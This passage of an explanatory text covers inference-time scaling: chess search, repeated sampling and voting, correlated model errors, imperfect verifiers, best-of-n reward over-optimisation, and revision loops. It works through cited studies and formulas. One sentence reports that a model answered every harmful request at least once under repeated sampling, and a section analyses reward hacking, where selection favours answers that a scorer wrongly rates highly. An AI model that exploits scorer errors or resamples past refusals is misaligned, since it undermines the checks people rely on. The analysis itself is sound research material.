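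Comparing Leela with AlphaZero comes close to the better-model test. Leela's newer network is much better, and by scoring each move once it almost matches AlphaZero with full search. Yet tree search adds 440 points to Leela over that simple method, not much less than the 478 it adds to AlphaZero, so the better network removed very little of the gain from search. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs differ in training and inputs, and two networks are too few to establish a trend.

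Networks without search have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million weights, designed around the geometry of the chessboard, on games that Leela had played against itself using search. On a rating scale that fixes the older 270-million-weight network at 2299, the new network reached 2374 with one evaluation per move and 2466 when it scored every legal move. Scoring every move still took only about a third of the older network's computation. Better networks have not made search unnecessary so far, and they have also improved programs that use it. When Monroe and colleagues put the same network into Leela's search, the full program was more than 100 points stronger than with an earlier network of similar size.

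Researchers disagree somewhat about how good these players are. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses "grandmaster-level" for a Leela network that won all five of its games against one person rated above 2100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, study the same network and think the evidence doesn't justify "grandmaster", since nobody has tested such networks in games with long thinking times. They seem right, given how much the Lichess rating depended on the opponents.

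The remaining errors are largely tactical. Miłosz and colleagues found that the network solved 99.9% of positions with a forced checkmate in one move and 58.0% of those with a forced checkmate in five. *CHSM8* (October 2026), a paper on another chess network, likewise notes that networks without search make tactical errors that an engine with search would avoid.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) offers a partial explanation. In a Leela network, the researchers found thousands of puzzles where an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output replaced it with a safer move. The network had computed future moves correctly, so it can look ahead even without a search. When the researchers ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The search was correcting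 errors that the network still made after extensive training on search results.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve their network through self-play without any search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points. The run lasted only about 2,000 training steps, so longer training might do better. In a separate experiment, training on puzzles alone raised the share of puzzles solved from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered playing strength by about 258 points, a loss that measuring only puzzles would have missed.

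All these networks learned from search. Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to score the training positions for Ruoss and colleagues' network one after another. The networks show that much of the computation for search can be done during training instead of during play, which is useful for someone who plans to play many games. The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the ratings above.

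### What the games supplied

Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. In these games, the search had an exact simulator, a limited set of moves, and a certain result that took almost no computation to determine.

With an exact simulator, a program can try a move, compute the resulting position and then take the move back. Software development is similar because a system can edit a copy of the code and run it, but it can't copy a customer who might reply angrily to an email. MuZero shows that a learned simulator can work, but it could train on as many real games as its computers could play. With less training, small errors add up. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole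 20-step sequence correctly 82% of the time and a 50-step sequence 61% of the time.

The rules of Go also determine who has won, so the network's estimates were corrected against actual results. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, but it played 10% of games to the end anyway to check how often resigning was a mistake. It set its threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won. A pipeline that abandons unpromising drafts early can also discard ones that would have turned out well. For tasks such as legal advice or business strategy, its operator usually has no certain result against which to measure how often this happens.

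A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, including passing, and a chess player has about 30 in a typical position. A network can give every move a probability, and the search can return to the same move hundreds of times. Without these repeat visits, the averages and visit counts in the PUCT formula mean little. Two paragraphs sampled from a language model are almost never identical, so if each paragraph were a move, each would start a new branch with a single visit. A designer can treat each word as a move instead, but then a 1,000-word answer is 1,000 moves deep. The other option is to search among a few drafts or plans that the model proposes, but then the search can never choose one that the model did not propose.

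Formal mathematics comes closest to the board games because a proof checker applies each step exactly and accepts only complete proofs. However, the number of possible steps is unlimited. Contest programming has tests that take little compute but can miss errors. A consultant's report usually has no simulator, no certain result and no list of legal moves.

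## Repeated sampling and voting

A pipeline can produce many candidates without a simulator or a list of legal moves by sending the same task to a model n times. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. No call depends on another's output, so all of them can run at once.

The effect of a larger n depends on how the pipeline uses the answers. If a proof checker can pick out a correct answer whenever there is one, the pipeline succeeds on every task for which at least one answer is correct. The share of such tasks is called coverage, or pass@n. Without a checker, pipelines often use majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer.

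### Coverage on one task

Suppose each sample solves a task with probability p, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent sample succeeds with probability p = 0.2, ten samples all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. With p = 0.001, a thousand samples give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and three thousand give about 95%. Each extra sample multiplies the probability of failure by 1 − p, so the probability of failing a single task falls exponentially with the number of samples.

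### Coverage on a benchmark

Tasks in a benchmark have very different values of p, so the average p is a poor guide to coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of them. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and extra samples on the easy ones add little.

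Much of this research uses data from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. One model resolved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. On MATH, a model with only 160 million weights solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, since the researchers checked only the final answer. On contest programming problems, the same model and the seven others in its family solved none, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem.

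Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the curve exp(anᵇ), where a and b are negative constants. When coverage is high, the failure rate therefore falls roughly as a power of n, much more slowly than exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how exponential curves for single tasks can average out to a power law.

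The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average failure rate after n samples is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

The benchmark's failure rate is 10% after 9 samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. A single task with p = 0.5 fails only 0.2% of the time after 9 samples. The benchmark improves more slowly because, after n samples, most of the remaining failures come from tasks with p near or below 1/n. Multiplying n by ten leaves about a tenth as many of those tasks.

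Real benchmarks often have more tasks near p = 0 than this. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the failure rate falls as n⁻ᵇ when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. With b = 0.3, ten times as many samples only halve the failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a case where failures fell faster than any power law. Under repeated sampling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered every harmful request at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible tasks slowed the average.

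A reliable power law would let an engineer use a small trial to forecast the benefit of a large sampling budget. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, warn that this can fail because the hardest tasks barely affect the curve at small n. They forecast more accurately by estimating how p varies across tasks and taking more of the trial's samples on hard ones.

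Any such forecast depends on an assumption about tasks that the trial never solved. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that success counts from n samples per task generally can't determine coverage beyond n samples, however many tasks the trial includes. They also calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 samples that would be consistent with results from 16 samples per problem. The highest rate in the range was 1.5 times the lowest in one of their four cases and over 2,600 times the lowest in another. Forecasts can still be useful in practice. When Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem, its predictions of coverage at up to 8,192 samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average.

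### What a majority vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, the share with a given answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore converges on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. A correct answer with a probability of only 30% wins, given enough samples, if no wrong answer reaches 30%.

More samples can also make voting less accurate. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As n grows, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) approaches 100%, while the chance that the vote picks the correct answer approaches zero. Because the margin is so small, it would take about 25,000 samples for the wrong answer to win the vote 95% of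 the time. The paper proposes a knockout tournament instead, in which the model compares candidates in pairs, so a rare correct answer can win if the model judges each pair better than chance.

Over a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy converges, often quickly, on the share of tasks for which the most frequent answer is correct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the best improvement from voting or from a model trained to score answers was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) likewise finds that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. By the growth test, repeated sampling does well on these problems with a perfect checker and badly with a vote.

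An early limit at least makes it possible to save computation. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) describes a procedure that stops sampling once the leading answer is very likely to be the model's most frequent one. If the first three answers agree, the procedure may stop there, leaving more computation for questions on which the answers conflict.

Voting also needs answers that a program can match with each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, because essays that are all worded differently would get one vote each.

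### When more votes lower accuracy

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions many times and took a majority vote. On several benchmarks, accuracy first rose and then fell as they added calls. They explain this by dividing questions into easy ones, where the model's most frequent answer is correct, and hard ones, where it is wrong. More calls raise accuracy on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones.

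A made-up benchmark with two possible answers per question shows how the two effects combine. The model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly on half the benchmark, and a 45% chance on the other half.

| Calls | Vote accuracy, easy half | Vote accuracy, hard half | Vote accuracy, all | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 42.5 | 68.2 | 91.5 |
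| 5 | 97.3 | 40.7 | 69.0 | 97.5 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 30.6 | 65.3 | 100.0 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 15.6 | 57.8 | 100.0 |
| 1,001 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Going from one call to three adds 8.9 points on the easy half and subtracts 2.5 on the hard half. Going from five calls to seven adds about 1.5 points on the easy half and subtracts slightly more on the hard half. After that, the easy half can barely improve further, while the hard half keeps getting worse.

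For a benchmark of this kind, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of calls as approximately

2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a correct answer on easy and hard ones. The formula gives 5.9 for the example, and the exact peak among odd numbers is five. If 80% of the questions were easy, the formula would give about ten. To use it, a developer needs some questions with known answers, since no one can tell from agreement among the samples whether a question is easy or hard.

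The same pattern appears with a newer model in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), where GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents had met a list of requirements. Its overall score rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. On the 19.8% of requirements that it usually misjudged, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote and never with nine. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used those same nine runs to group the requirements.

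More samples don't always reduce accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues report that voting improves with more samples, with a few exceptions, and GPT-OSS-20B still gained accuracy between 10 and 100 samples on four benchmarks. That model is much better than GPT-3.5, so its most frequent answer is probably correct on more questions. A better model raises the limit on voting's accuracy, but the limit remains as long as the model's most frequent answer to some questions is wrong.

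### Correlated errors

The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Samples from one model violate the second condition. They may be independent on any single question, but a question that is hard for one sample is hard for all, so their errors are correlated across a benchmark.

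A standard formula converts N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent ones. This effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes, so at ρ = 0.1 even a thousand attempts count as about ten. Measured correlations can be much higher. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.97 for samples from the same model, and at those values no number of samples counts as even two independent ones.

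The formula can also overstate the benefit of voting. In the two-answer example, ρ is about 0.18, so the vote should be worth nearly six independent votes at most. Five independent voters who were each right 65% of the time would reach 76% accuracy, but the accuracy of the actual vote falls to 50%. The formula measures how much the split of the votes varies, not whether the voters favour the same wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with very many voters, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and that share is half in the example.

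Giving each sample different instructions did not solve the problem in the system that *Model Capability Dominates* describes. The system was for a mathematics competition, and some voters began with small cases while others worked backwards. The quality of the model mattered far more than the variety of prompts.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of having them vote together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, voting as judges, were worth just over two independent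 votes and did little or no better than the best judge alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper's conclusion from this that the group "knows" the answer is too generous, because on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

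### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A developer limited to six model calls could make them all to the best available model or divide them among several models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both options with a system in which a further model reads the six answers and writes a final one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, the system scored 65.7 when all six answers came from the best model and 59.1 when each came from a different model. The six models' individual scores ranged from 25.4 to 53.1, so mixing them meant replacing good answers with worse ones.

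They also built a task meant to favour mixing models, which combined three subjects and had a specialist model for each. Only two mixtures beat repeated use of the right specialist, by 0.17% and 0.35%. That comparison assumes someone already knows which model is best for each question.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, a study of 113 questions about future events. They averaged the models' probabilities and found that the best team of five forecasts used four different models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Their search allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so it could not have chosen a team made up of a single model. In a separate test without that limit, mixtures of three models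 beat each of their members. But Aitchison and colleagues chose the mixtures on the same questions they used to score them, and they give no margins of error.

The arithmetic of averaging explains much of the disagreement. Suppose two models forecast an event at 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The mean forecast has a lower squared error than the models do on average whenever their forecasts differ, but here it is still much worse than the better model's forecast. Combining models is more likely to beat the best one when they are about equally good, which was true of the forecasters but not of Li and colleagues' six models.

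Adding a weaker model can also help a vote by reducing the share of votes that go to a popular wrong answer. Take the model that is right 45% of the time and gives one wrong answer 46% of the time. Suppose a weaker model is right 30% of the time, gives that same wrong answer 10% of the time, and spreads its other errors across many answers. If half the samples come from each model, the correct answer gets 37.5% of the votes and the popular wrong one gets 28%.

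Komiyama and colleagues report a case like this on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With unlimited votes, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and a weaker model 73.0%, while a weighted mixture would reach 93.3%, one problem more than GPT-OSS-20B alone. Other measured gains are also small. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes choosing models for the information they provide jointly. Four models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate models. Iyengar calculates that mixing one pair of models on MATH would add 5 points of coverage if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6.

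These gains may shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers and architectures. Some of that similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly would be counted as making the same error.

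## Choosing among candidates with imperfect verifiers

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier can pick out a rare correct answer, because it examines each candidate separately. High coverage is useful only if the verifier recognises the correct candidate. For example, a list of all 10,000 four-digit codes contains the code to any safe that uses one, but it is useful only to someone who can try the codes.

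### From proof checkers to judges

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class it as an oracle because it accepts only valid proofs. It may run out of time on a valid proof, but the pipeline can then generate another. However, it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question.

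Unit tests are less reliable because they miss any error that their inputs don't trigger. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off everything after the decimal point passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Reward models and judges can assess work that no test covers, such as an essay. A reward model is a network trained to score answers, often on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A judge is a general language model instructed to evaluate an answer. Both make many more errors than a good set of tests. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

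Reward models usually rank above judges, but the evidence for this is weak. Iyengar also tested Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it gave only about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

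### The precision of an accepted answer

Suppose that 2% of a model's candidates are correct, and that a verifier accepts every correct candidate and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts all 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 69 accepted candidates, or 29%, are correct. This share is the verifier's precision, and Bayes' rule gives it in general as

pt / (pt + f(1 − p))

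Here p is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f is the false-positive rate. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, the verifier accepts more wrong candidates than correct ones on average, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1.

The pipeline could keep sampling until the verifier accepts something. That makes it more likely to return an answer, but the answer still has a 29% chance of being correct, because every accepted candidate comes from the same mixture. The table shows the results, in percentages, if the pipeline draws n samples and returns a random one of those accepted.

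| n | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 93.1 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| 50 | 63.6 | 28.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 29.0 | 71.0 | 0.0 |

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected number of draws needed for an acceptance is one divided by the acceptance rate, or about 14.5 here. It also shows that the gain from resampling depends on t − f, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If the verifier accepts both at the same rate, resampling gains nothing, even if that rate is very low.

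Better checks would help far more than more samples. If a candidate had to pass three independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the combined rate would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and precision would rise from 29% to about 99%.

Checks by similar models, like their votes, are not independent, because an answer convincing enough to pass one check often passes the others. Suppose 4% of wrong answers pass every check, and each check accepts about 1% of the rest. A single check still has a false-positive rate of 5%, but three checks now raise precision only to 34%, and a hundred would not raise it further.

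Judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted half of the wrong answers at random, the figure would have been about 15%.

A pipeline can also poll judges repeatedly and accept an answer by majority vote. Iyengar proves that this lowers the best achievable precision if it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied acceptance by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for correct ones, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the extra calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 samples per question, they added 4.8 percentage points of accuracy.

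### The limit on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by sampling programs until one passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to check whether the passing programs were correct.

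For each model, the accuracy that unlimited resampling would reach is the share of correct programs among those that passed the tests. This ceiling was lower for weaker models. For some, it was below the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, so no sampling budget could close the gap. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

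Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate on HumanEval rises with model quality, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found that stronger models produce fewer false positives. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong.

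Both findings can be true. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests, about 31% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model is much safer to use, but the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Iyengar therefore advises anyone who relies on automated checks for safety to remeasure the checks' error rates whenever the model changes. With reward models, raising the pass mark for the stronger model removed the effect, but a fixed set of tests has no pass mark to raise.

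So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In many uses it is worse, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each model 1 point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

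Later attempts are riskier because the tasks that reach them are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation based on Llama 3.1 8B. They assume that 58% of tasks are easy, that each sample has an 87% chance of solving an easy task and a 13% chance of solving a hard one, and that the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The first sample has a 56% chance of being correct and an 11% chance of being wrong but accepted. If the tests reject it, the task is probably hard, and the chances for the second sample are 26% and 19%. For a third sample they are 15% and 21%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after two attempts.

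These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and unusually thin tests, so the specific optimum won't carry over to a current system. It also varied between models, and with low penalties, Code Llama could benefit from many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B. But the ceiling follows from Bayes' rule and applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

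With a fixed budget, every extra check by the judge leaves less money for samples. If a sample and a check each cost one unit, 64 units are enough for 32 samples with one check each, or six samples with nine checks each.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses between such plans after a small trial. A developer draws perhaps 32 samples on each of several tasks with known answers and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT uses these results to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated checks make the same mistake. It then calculates the expected accuracy of each plan within the budget and picks the best.

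The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost on new questions, compared with the best plan in hindsight. The third rule, which Iyengar adapted from earlier research, increases samples faster than checks as the budget grows.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one check per sample | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks per sample | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| More of both, but samples faster | 0.05 | 1.20 |
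| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On GPQA, running nine checks improved accuracy when the number of samples stayed the same. But always running nine did worse than always running one, because the extra checks replaced too many samples.

The number of attempts also affects how strict a verifier should be. In a test on real software issues, an agent made one attempt at each issue, and a judge rated the patch from 0 to 1. Discarding patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

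A pipeline can also save computation by stopping as soon as the verifier accepts a candidate, since further samples can't improve the verifier's precision. On contest programming problems, stopping early matched the accuracy of a fixed plan with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a point.

Iyengar tested SPLIT on existing public data, and its advantage over simple rules was sometimes small. On contest problems with real tests, it beat the rule of always using the strongest model by 0.32 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. On MATH, it won by about 12 points, mainly because the simple rule submits nothing when the budget is too small for one sample from the large model. SPLIT also needs tasks with known answers, which are hard to get in the domains where verifiers are weakest.

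### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward models score candidates instead of marking them right or wrong, so a pipeline can use best-of-n and return the candidate with the highest score. Drawing more samples can then lower accuracy, even when there is no penalty for wrong answers. The highest score never falls as n grows, but an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model has made an error, and choosing the highest score favours both kinds of answer.

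In an invented example, a verifier gives low scores to half of a model's answers, and 20% of those are correct. Another 49% get high scores, and 90% of those are correct. The last 1% get the highest scores, perhaps because they are confident and well formatted, but only 10% of them are correct.

| n | Chance that the returned answer is from the top 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 54.2% |
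| 6 | 5.9% | 84.2% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 78.1% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 16.1% |

Six samples are much better than one, but 64 are slightly worse than one. This decline is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score remained high.

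Over-optimisation is hard to measure on open-ended tasks, where nobody knows the true quality of an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoids this problem by treating the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth and selecting answers with another. The fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the second model, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get before it fell.

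Results improve slowly as the scorer gets more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The results fit a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only about 40% over that range.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers. With few samples, the group with the higher average usually supplies the top score. With many, the top score is an extreme one, and the group with the more spread-out scores is more likely to supply it. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

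n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The turning point is then about 90 samples. If the lead is only 1 point, it is about 7.

Yano and colleagues propose estimating these values without known answers by splitting the scores into two groups and assuming the answers in the higher-scoring group are correct. That assumption fails when the scorer scores a common wrong answer highly, which is when a developer most needs the warning.

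### How far best-of-n can go

Researchers often measure over-optimisation by how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. To calculate it for best-of-n, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below the returned one. The returned answer ranks below a given u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, the divergence is

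∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 for ten samples, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound, and the true value can be much lower when a model repeats itself. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many samples are drawn.

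The same density locates the best n. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, best-of-n delivers an average quality of ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the peak by setting the derivative with respect to n to zero:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the example above, the peak is at about six samples. To use the condition, a developer has to know r(u), which again requires answers of known quality.

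Huang and colleagues ask whether any other method could make better use of the same scorer. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy by at most roughly

C log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

Here C is large if the model rarely produces the answers that the ideal policy would give, and ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's typical answers. The first term shrinks as n grows because good answers become more likely to appear. The second grows because rare answers also become more likely to appear, and the scorer may be badly wrong about them. With ε = 0.1, for example, a scorer could be exactly right on 99% of answers and wrong by a full point on the other 1%, and a hundred samples would probably include at least one answer it scores wrongly.

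With the best choice of n, the shortfall of best-of-n is roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. Making the scorer's error eight times smaller would make this shortfall only four times smaller. Best-of-n reaches the optimum if the ideal policy makes no answer more than a fixed number of times likelier than the model does. Tasks with right or wrong answers meet this condition when the model has a reasonable chance of being right.

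For other tasks, Huang and colleagues propose a method that selects at random among the answers whose scores exceed a threshold, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always returning the top answer. This limits the influence of any single error, so the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n, the simpler method. Block also worked on the earlier paper. They argue that average reward means little for chat or creative writing, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but not how many points each deserves. If the goal is to win such comparisons as often as possible, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. They add that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than the proposed alternative or needed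 fewer samples.

The defence still depends on choosing n well. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n over-optimises when n is too large, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know what n is too large for a particular prompt.

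## Revision loops in proof and program search

A revision loop checks a candidate, puts the result into the next prompt and asks the model for a better version. It therefore makes use of failed candidates, which best-of-n discards. GenCorrect works this way, and so does a long run in which an agent tests and corrects its own work.

### What feedback adds and what it can lock in

Suppose a correct program needs four parts, and a model gets each part right 30% of the time. A single sample gets all four right with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so ten independent samples include a correct program only 8% of the time. Now suppose a test shows which parts work, and each revision keeps those and rewrites the rest. After k attempts, the chance that all four parts work is (1 − 0.7ᵏ)⁴, which is 89% for ten attempts. The loop can produce a program that the model would almost never write in a single attempt,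 because the model can get different parts right in different attempts.

Revising an earlier attempt can also do harm. Suppose 40% of first attempts use an algorithm that can't work, and the model keeps patching it instead of starting again. A single loop can then succeed at most 60% of the time, however long it runs. Starting a second loop from scratch gives the model another chance to choose an algorithm that can work.

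| Use of the calls | Success with 10 calls | Success with 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 5% | 9% |
| One loop | 54% | 60% |
| Two loops with half the calls each | 49% | 78% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the best mix of sampling and revision depends on the budget. With ten calls, it is slightly better to keep revising one program, but with twenty it is much better to start twice.

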